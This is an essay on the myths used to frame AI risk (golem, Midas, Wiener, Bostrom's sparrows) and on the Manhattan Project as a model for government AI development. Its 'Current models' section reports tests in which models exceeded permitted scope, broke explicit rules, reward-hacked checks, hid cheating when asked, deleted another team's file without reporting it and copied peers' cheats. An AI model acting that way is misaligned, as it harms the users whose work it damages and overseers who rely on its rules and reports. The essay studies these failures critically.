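Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague was a real scholar who died in 1609, but the surviving stories about him and a golem come from the nineteenth century or later. In the legend, he shapes the golem from clay and brings it to life by putting a name of God in its mouth. Every Friday he takes the name out so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem rampages through the Jewish quarter until he removes the name. In a version that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water, and it keeps fetching water until the house floods. The golem is strong and obedient but cannot judge what an order is for.

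Jacob Grimm printed a Polish version in 1808 in which the golem grows taller every day. Its owner can stop it only by rubbing out a letter on its forehead, which he can no longer reach. He orders it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay collapses and crushes him.

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), the apprentice uses one of his master's spells to make a broom fetch water for a bath. The broom does what he wants and the tub fills, but he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, which makes things worse because both halves get up and fetch water. The sorcerer returns and sends the brooms back to their corner. The problem is that the apprentice cannot stop the broom, not that he gave it the wrong order.

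### Norbert Wiener and literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He cited a checkers program that revised its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

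Wiener worried that such machines would act faster than people could understand them. If the apprentice had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though he could have switched the factory off at any time. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel his body's position.

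AI researchers still quote Wiener's conclusion that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger he describes combines an incompletely stated goal with the lack of a good way to intervene. Ovid's Midas faces only the first problem, because Bacchus lets him take the wish back.

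Wiener returned to the tales in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague", but he made more use of W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, an old soldier returns from India with a dried paw that grants wishes. His host wishes for £200, and soon a man from the factory where the host's son works arrives to say that the son has died in an accident and the company is offering the parents £200. They wish him back, hear knocking at the door in the night, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

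Wiener concluded that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and that learning machines would probably be the same. He was thinking of nuclear war. A machine trained on a war game would pursue victory as the game defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless that definition included survival.

Two of Wiener's stories do not support him, because they are about malice and clearer instructions would not have helped. In Jacobs's tale, a holy man has enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so it exists to punish people for wishing. A merely literal power could have produced £200 in many easier ways than a fatal accident. Wiener also cites the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who opens a jar and releases a jinni. The fisherman has not worded a wish badly. The jinni has vowed to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives by tricking him back into the jar.

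Wiener's practical advice was more modest than his examples. He would not ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over if it headed for a tree. He wanted an expert translator to correct a translating machine, and a doctor to stay involved when a machine made diagnoses. He accepted that failsafe devices could protect against dangers people already understood, but thought they were of little use against dangers nobody had recognized.

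### The King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made Midas the usual name for Wiener's worry. In slides for one talk, he put Wiener's sentence and King Midas together under the heading "Value misalignment". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, quotes him describing a robot that pursues the wrong objective "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". In an article for BBVA OpenMind, Russell says he expects trouble to come from people giving machines objectives that don't quite match their own, and he dismisses the spontaneously evil machine of the films as vanishingly unlikely.

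An optimiser is a system that searches through possible actions for the one that scores highest on some objective. The technical claim is that if the objective omits something people value, an optimiser will tend to sacrifice it whenever doing so raises the score, even slightly.

Wiener's bottle factory can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose customers buy 600 bottles a day at £1 each, and each bottle costs 40p to make. The owner earns £360 a day by making exactly 600. A machine whose objective is to make as many bottles as possible makes 2,000 a day, which cost £800 and bring in £600. After 180 days it has lost £36,000 and filled a warehouse with 252,000 unsold bottles.

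The owner now changes the objective to profit, and the machine goes back to making 600. But the factory also discharges waste water into a river, and treating the water costs £10 an hour. The owner cares about the river but has left it out of the objective.

| Hours of treatment a day | Profit, which the machine counts | Damage to the river, as the owner values it | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
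| 10 | £260 | £20 | £240 |
| 5 | £310 | £150 | £160 |
| 0 | £360 | £600 | −£240 |

The owner would choose ten hours of treatment. The machine chooses none, because that adds £100 to profit and its calculation leaves out the extra £580 of damage. A more capable machine could do more harm. If it found a process that cut costs to 30p a bottle but did £6,000 of damage a day, it would adopt the process for another £60 of profit.

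The machine sacrifices the river in this example because protecting it costs money. If the factory needed clean river water to make bottles, the machine would protect the river without being told to. So a machine sacrifices something its objective omits when protecting that thing conflicts with the objective.

The owner could add the river to the objective, but the machine might then run noisy equipment all night. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that programmers who try to list everything a self-driving car should care about always leave something out. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag.

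Russell therefore proposes machines that are uncertain what the true objective is. In the factory, such a machine would recognize that the owner might care about the river. Ending treatment gains £100 but costs £580 if the owner does care, so continuing treatment is the better choice if the machine thinks the chance of that is above about 17%. Asking the owner costs almost nothing, so the machine would have reason to ask even if it thought the chance was much lower. In a review of Russell's book, AI and Faith explains that such a machine would also let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it has misunderstood the objective.

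### Prometheus and Frankenstein

Two other stories often appear beside these but concern different failures. In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humanity. Zeus chains him to a rock and sends Pandora to bring troubles to mankind. The fire works as people hope, but Zeus objects to humans having it. The story therefore suggests controls on access, such as guarding a powerful model against theft or licensing the people who use it, rather than more carefully worded objectives.

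Mary Shelley gave *Frankenstein* (1818) the subtitle *The Modern Prometheus*, but her plot is about a creator who abandons his creation. Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away from it in disgust. It teaches itself to speak and read, tries to befriend a family, and turns violent after people reject it. It asks Victor to make it a companion, and he agrees but destroys the companion before finishing it. The creature then kills Victor's friend Clerval and Victor's bride.

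Victor fails by abandoning his creature. He never gives it a task, so it cannot misinterpret one. The book suggests that makers have a duty to look after their creations and answer for what those creations do, and perhaps a duty to the creations themselves. This applies to AI only if a machine can have interests, or if leaving it unsupervised makes it dangerous. Giving a system the right objective and supervising it after release are separate problems, and a company could solve either one without solving the other.

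### The sparrows and the ants

Some writers in the debate have invented their own fables. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a flock of sparrows who decide that an owl could help them build nests, care for their young and watch for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. Most fly off to look, and the few who stay behind struggle to work out how to tame an owl without having one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

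Bostrom's point is that the sparrows should work out how to tame an owl before they bring one home, and it does not require the owl to misunderstand anything. But he chose an animal that eats small birds, which makes the danger obvious from the start. A fable about people and wolf cubs could end with the dog, which our ancestors domesticated without any theory of how to do it. AI researchers, unlike the sparrows, can also practise on weaker systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. That makes it easier to learn how to control one but does not guarantee that they will learn in time.

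In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In one, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms, release them beside the ant colonies, and spear them. Some ants die as a result, and the ants could not understand what an anteater farm is even if the humans tried to explain.

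Conitzer then tries safer arrangements. Humans who may only give information cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, who die from a fungus. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognize can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal. In another memoir, humans must leave anthills exactly as they are, so they take over other planets to protect the anthills while the ants stay on Earth. In the last, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of the ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

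The anteater farm resembles the Midas story, except that the ants could neither have foreseen the farm nor recognized the mistake later. Anyone can see afterwards that Midas should have made an exception for food. This difference is also a problem for Russell's proposal, because having a machine ask people what they want only works if they understand the question.

Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible, and he applies his conclusion only to AI that is as far above people as people are above ants. He suspects that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind, for which their methods may work. People can also use language and science to learn about things they do not understand. Conitzer doubts that this ability is unlimited, and notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory after a century. His doubt is reasonable, but people can use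 quantum theory and argue about what to build with it, which is far more than ants can do with human knowledge.

### Current models

The stories of Midas's wish and the golem carrying water lead people to expect machines to misunderstand instructions. That expectation suited earlier systems fairly well. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Russell, wrote that AI "lacks common sense, and simply does whatever we've asked it to". The Future of Life Institute imagined a household robot that finds no meat in the kitchen and cooks the cat for dinner.

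The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity was unlikely to misread its instructions. He was largely right, since today's leading models usually work out what a person means, but some still cheat even when they understand the request.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they could do. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited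 actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models differ from the golem, which floods the house because it doesn't know better.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, which measures how often 20 models reward hack on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

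Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model attempted 25 scenarios five times, which is few enough to leave wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. Sampling error cannot, however, explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. The story of the monkey's paw makes disaster look like the natural result of a wish, but these results suggest that it depends a great deal on how a company builds and trains its model.

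One of Gray Swan's examples resembles the old stories. An agent was asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It achieved the stated goal but sacrificed something the request had left out, much as the factory did with the river.

The Midas story may also fit model training better than it fits users' requests. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model receives a reward when it reaches a goal. If the developer rewards it for passing an automatic check, it may learn to pass the check by any available means. Like Midas, the developer then gets literally what it asked for. A user who later gives the model a clear instruction may still suffer from the developer's mistake, and rewording the instruction may not help.

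The apprentice's attempt to stop the broom with an axe has a loose counterpart in experiments with groups of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The obvious correction was to label the cheat as rejected, but most agents copied it anyway, so catching one cheat does little good if the other agents can still read how it worked.

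### Stories written to have a moral

A sceptic can reject all these tales as evidence about machines because storytellers chose the details, such as the son's death in Jacobs's story and the owl in Bostrom's. The introduction to an essay by Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein and the Y2K bug among the scares of past centuries. It quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

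The complaint about psychology works against the vengeful jinni but not against Midas, whose golden touch involves no desire to dominate anyone. The point about authors is harder to answer, because people who retell these stories also change them. In Russell's version, as AI and Faith reports it, Midas turns his family to gold and dies in misery, neither of which happens in Ovid. Russell did not invent the death, since Aristotle already mentions a Midas who starves, but it suits an argument about irreversible mistakes much better than Ovid's ending, in which Midas washes away the golden touch in a river.

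The best reply is that the story of Midas's bread turning to gold shows how an order can leave out something the person giving it cares about, though only tests like Gray Swan's can measure how often real systems behave this way. The phrase "the King Midas problem" is also a quick way to remind an engineer to ask what an objective leaves out.

The name can also lead people to look for the wrong problem. A company that expected a golem might test whether its model understood instructions, and would approve a model that could explain every rule but still broke them.

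## The Manhattan Project as a model for building advanced AI

Unlike the golem and the monkey's paw, the Manhattan Project happened, so historians know what it cost, who ran it and much about why it worked. Most people who cite it in debates about AI want a government to run a similar project. That is good advice only if a government could reproduce, for AI, what made the original succeed.

### From fission to Trinity

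Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Physicists soon realized that this process, called fission, might set off a chain reaction that released enormous energy. Less than seven years later, on 16 July 1945, the US Army exploded the first atomic device in a test called Trinity in the New Mexico desert.

Little happened in the first three of those years. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium in 1939, and he set up a small committee. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, calls the period that followed "not-terribly-productive". The US government expanded the work because of encouraging calculations from Britain, and in 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took it over.

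Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, engineers used three methods to separate the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one. At Hanford in Washington State, they built reactors to make plutonium, another possible explosive. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bombs. In 1944 his scientists found that plutonium would not work in their simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another. They switched to a harder design that squeezes a ball of plutonium inwards. By August 1945 the project had a working uranium bomb and a working plutonium bomb.

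Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, guessed in 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and most of them did not know what they were making. Most of the project was construction, though people remember the physicists. Wellerstein points out that Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80% of the money and Los Alamos only 4%.

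Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds because Bush had warned him that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked where the money was going, including Senator Harry Truman. Eventually they told a few congressional leaders about the project, who approved further funds and kept their colleagues quiet.

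### Calls for a second project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the Manhattan Project as a model in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls such a project the only sane option. He expects officials to be slow at first, as they were with the bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of government money, but within a few years the government was building whole towns for the bomb project.

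Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company cannot stop foreign spies from copying its models, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also fears that competing companies will rush past safety problems. The government might work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect the army to employ the researchers. The companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He would not conceal the project from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders.

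He predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still separate and competing, so the forecast has not come true, though it still could.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed the idea in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners suggested multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which makes manufacturers fill those orders before others. Both measures look more like ordinary defence procurement than like Los Alamos, and the commissioners did not specify how much money either should receive.

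All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the president launched the national AI effort that followed. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the Commission used its next annual report to ask Congress for another large initiative, this time on quantum technology.

The Department of Energy took up the comparison in 2025. The comparison suits the department, which descends from the Manhattan Project through the Atomic Energy Commission and still owns the project's laboratories. Daniel Poneman traces that history in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He thinks the analogy between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that some of the institutions the project left behind could still be useful for AI.

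"We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in February 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The event brought together more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and staff from OpenAI. In May the department posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* A contributor replied a week later in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* that the original project was a warning about secrecy and national rivalry, not a blueprint. Wright repeated the comparison in July, as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports. These statements contain no budget, organization or target, so it is hard to say what acting on them would involve.

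### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a programme to apply AI to science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, its laboratories and the government's scientific data in one platform, and use it to train models and automate experiments. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its programmes depend on funding from Congress.

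Scientific American noted at the time that Trump had set no defined budget and had signed the order amid large cuts to research grants. Modest funding has followed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced over $320 million of investments in December 2025. In July 2026, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported over $250 million more for research awards and over $800 million from partners. Some of the partners' share may be goods and services, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts total federal commitments above $5 billion and attributes the figure to the White House.

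The department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to the same article. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. By October there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). This is a large grant programme with shared computers, and its researchers work on hundreds of different problems, whereas those under Groves all worked on one.

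The Genesis Mission's future is also less secure than the language used to describe it suggests. Darío Gil, who runs it, says in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to make it last. He disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it in an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and one year is too soon to judge whether it will.

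CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* is harsher, calling Genesis "industrial policy with national security branding" because the government picks its corporate partners first and settles who owns the results later. Whether or not that is fair to Genesis, comparing any programme to the Manhattan Project can shield it from scrutiny, because voters ask fewer questions about contracts when they think of the spending as part of a war.

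### Known physics and a clear target

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, describes five differences and one similarity between AI development and the Manhattan Project. The first difference is that physicists had done the hard science before the project began. By 1942 they had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research to draw on and understood the principles of fission. Nobody understands the principles of intelligence as well, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment.

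This objection has held up poorly as a forecast of what AI could do. Companies made their models far more capable largely by building them bigger and training them with more data and computing power, without first finding a theory of intelligence. The objection is stronger when applied to control. Physicists at Los Alamos could estimate how much plutonium would explode before they had any to test, whereas AI developers cannot calculate in advance whether a new model will obey its instructions. Gray Swan's tests show that current models differ widely in how reliably they do so. A crash programme could therefore quickly produce a very powerful system that its builders are still unsure how to control.

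The second difference is that the Manhattan Project had a narrow technical goal. After the Trinity test, everyone involved knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina doubt that people could agree on when someone had built AGI, because researchers who study animals already struggle to agree on tests for intelligence.

The Commission's proposal has this problem. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half describes AI near human level, while the second describes superintelligence, which might come years later or not at all. If Congress had created the programme, today's models would pass on some tasks, such as proving theorems, and fail on others, and nobody could say whether the job was finished.

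Official language has since become looser. On *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, "Super Intelligence" covers the Genesis Mission, data-centre permits and lessons for schoolchildren. A government that uses the term this loosely could claim to have won the race whenever it liked, or keep asking for money indefinitely because it would never have to admit that it had reached its goal.

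### A gamble that paid off

Wellerstein objects to the way people invoke the Manhattan Project in general. He set up an email alert for the phrase and found someone calling for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. He wrote in 2012 and 2013 and does not discuss AGI, but his account of what such people leave out applies well to it.

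People who use the Manhattan Project as a model for building advanced AI leave out the odds it faced. *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the project as a huge gamble that looks like a safe bet only because we know how it ended. This is compatible with Martin and Halina's claim that the project rested on well-understood principles. The builders knew from physics that a bomb was probably possible, but they didn't know whether they could make enough uranium or plutonium before the war ended. The project also cost five times what Vannevar Bush had guessed.

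The Manhattan Project's success also doesn't show how often crash programmes succeed. The American "War on Cancer" had a national goal and a large budget too. It improved treatment and taught researchers a lot, but cancer still kills huge numbers of people, and Wellerstein notes that few people invoke it as a model. Any estimate of what a government AI project would achieve should consider disappointing programmes as well as the Manhattan Project.

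They also leave out how hard the project was to stop. It began because scientists feared a German bomb, and they first thought of their own as a deterrent. Germany never built a real production programme and surrendered two months before Trinity. By then the US government had invested so much that its leaders barely discussed whether to finish. They turned to Japan instead, and after the war the government greatly expanded the weapons complex.

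This part of the history may be the most useful for AI. If the United States started a project because it feared that China was close to superintelligence, and then learned that China was not, the original reason for haste would be gone, but the data centres, contracts and careers would remain. The law creating such a project could include conditions for stopping it, though the Commission did not suggest any.

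Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only if there were a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is such a threat, so the two might agree about when such a project is justified but disagree about whether AI justifies one.

### Secrecy

Secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress and the American public but not from Joseph Stalin, whose spies penetrated it deeply. The best known, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Wellerstein adds that Germany and Japan probably stayed ignorant because they gathered so little intelligence in the United States. They missed several high-profile leaks.

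Security is one of the main arguments for a national AI project. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, calls the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by agents of the Chinese Communist Party. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

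These reports give good reasons to think a government could protect a model better than a start-up can, but the Manhattan Project suggests that even a wartime army, with censors and fenced-off towns, might not protect it well enough. A leak could also do more damage this time. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's information by 1945 but still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took them four years. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. If a project's whole strategy depends on keeping a lead of several months, one successful theft could erase that lead.

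### Companies in the state's place

The third difference Martin and Halina identify is that the war let the government put almost everyone with the right skills to work on one goal, whereas AI researchers work for rival businesses. Many of Europe's best physicists had already fled to the United States in the 1930s. Martin and Halina suspect that many who praise the Manhattan Project would be appalled if officials took them from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory.

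Joon Baek, a software engineer writing for ORF, an Indian think tank, adds that governments kept tight control of nuclear technology from the start but have no such monopoly over AI. Companies pay for much of the research, and anyone with the skills can download and adapt an open model. He concludes that a plan for the government to act alone is based on a misunderstanding of who has the technology.

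Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which private industry developed after the government had built its weapons. With AI, the civilian products came first, and companies already sell them around the world. Groves could start with a small field of physics and keep it secret, but an American president today would have to take over part of an existing industry in public view, then decide which of its products people could keep using.

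*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, questions whether the state would need to run such a project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but the reply notes that private inventors and firms developed it and that governments mostly buy it. Steel, computing and explosives followed a similar course. Martin and Halina also prefer the electrical grid as a comparison, because it grew piecemeal in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

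Whether the Manhattan Project or electrification is the better model for AI depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is a general-purpose component of thousands of products, the government can remain a customer and regulator. If a single system could give its owner a decisive military advantage, few governments would leave it with a private company. Aschenbrenner assumes the second case, but the Manhattan Project doesn't prove him right, because its physicists already knew they were building a weapon.

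Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a critic of the analogy, supports his worry about chief executives. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, she compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could harm millions of people. But she notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with giving the president sole authority to launch. Moving control of superintelligence from a company to the White House would still leave one person with too much power, unless Congress or the courts could restrain the president.

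### Spending then and now

The fourth difference is money. In 2019, Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in current dollars and thought such concentrated spending was nearly impossible in peacetime. They wrote that the world might invest that much in AI over several decades.

Company spending has since far exceeded that. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, or $30 billion roughly every two weeks.

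A fairer comparison adjusts for the size of the economy. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked in 1944, at a little under half of its $2 billion total.

| | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year | about $0.94 billion | about $740 billion |
| US output | about $220 billion | about $32 trillion |
| Share of output | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The companies' share is more than five times as large. Even if Groves had spent the entire $2 billion in 1944, it would have been only 0.9% of output. A programme with the same share of today's economy as the Manhattan Project had at its peak would cost about $135 billion a year, which is less than any of the four companies plans to spend. The Genesis Mission is far smaller than both the Manhattan Project and the companies' programmes. If the $5 billion figure is right and the government spent it all in one year, it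 would be about 0.016% of output.

The comparison overstates the AI effort in some ways. The four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud computing, and they build many of their data centres outside the United States. Much of the equipment would be useful even if nobody achieved AGI, whereas a plant for separating uranium had few other uses. The $740 billion pays for four competing efforts, while Groves could move money and people between methods when something failed.

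The figure also understates the effort because it leaves out researchers' salaries and all direct spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Money is also a poor measure of priority in wartime. The Manhattan Project could claim scarce materials and workers ahead of other users, which no company can do, however rich. The "DX Rating" the Commission proposed would give AI suppliers some of that priority.

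Still, a shortage of money is no longer a good reason for a government project. The division of spending even resembles the Manhattan Project's, with most of the money going to huge industrial sites and much less to scientists.

### What a government could add

People who defend the comparison can accept most of these objections and reply that they meant only that the country should bring the same scale, urgency and coordination to AI, not that AI is like nuclear physics. The official statements fit this reading. Wright told reporters at Los Alamos that AI was moving incredibly fast and "it's critical that we win this race", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. In his order, Trump compares the two only in "urgency and ambition".

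This reply is reasonable, but it makes the example much less persuasive. People cite the Manhattan Project because it succeeded, and it succeeded partly because the physics was known and the target was clear. A project with the same scale, urgency and coordination but without those advantages could just as easily fall short of its goal, as the War on Cancer did.

The companies already provide the scale and plenty of urgency, since each fears that another will build advanced AI first. Martin and Halina's fifth difference was that no worry about AI matched the fear of a Nazi bomb. Many people in Washington, thinking of China, would now disagree. But the wartime fear was sincere and mistaken, so its strength was a poor guide to what Germany was doing. An American crash programme might also make China hurry, a problem Groves did not face with Germany.

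The case for government involvement is strongest on coordination. Officials could make companies share what they learn about safety, protect their models from theft, or delay a dangerous system without giving a domestic rival the lead. None of this requires a secret laboratory, and regulators might achieve some of it through ordinary laws. Merging the companies would go further, but it would also remove the competition that now lets one firm expose another's mistakes.

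The one similarity Martin and Halina see between the Manhattan Project and building advanced AI is that succeeding at building a technology is different from succeeding at managing it. Many of the scientists who made the bomb objected to its use on cities, but they had little influence over the decision. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly so that the builders do not decide alone, and the Manhattan Project shows that a state can take that decision away from them. It gives less reason to trust that the state will then decide well. Fewer than a dozen people set wartime policy on the bomb, and Wellerstein writes that the United States ended the war without a coherent plan for atomic energy at home or abroad.

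## The atomic scientists as a moral precedent

People also use the history of the atomic bomb to tell AI researchers how to behave. Some of the physicists who worked on it saw the danger years in advance. They tried keeping secrets, checking their calculations, resigning and petitioning the president, with very different results. People who cite these episodes today sometimes get the results wrong.

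### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after fleeing Nazi Germany for England. If a neutron hitting a nucleus released two more neutrons, each of those could hit another nucleus, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money.

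The discovery of fission made the idea of a nuclear chain reaction practical. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on fission quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a chain reaction because it probably wouldn't happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions. People who disagree about superintelligence often disagree in the same way about what caution requires.

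By March their experiments had shown that fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Szilard's friends won over physicists in Britain and a competing group in Washington. Under their plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to secure credit for being first, and the journals would hold the papers back.

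The pact still needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, and he refused. He believed in open science and did not expect a bomb for many years. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group. If others published first, he might lose funding for his work on nuclear power. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have persuaded the French more easily.

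Katja Grace's 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, examines how much Szilard achieved. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions. Szilard's patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and Joliot-Curie's publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. But Szilard got many sensitive results withheld, and he probably slowed the German project somewhat. That may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

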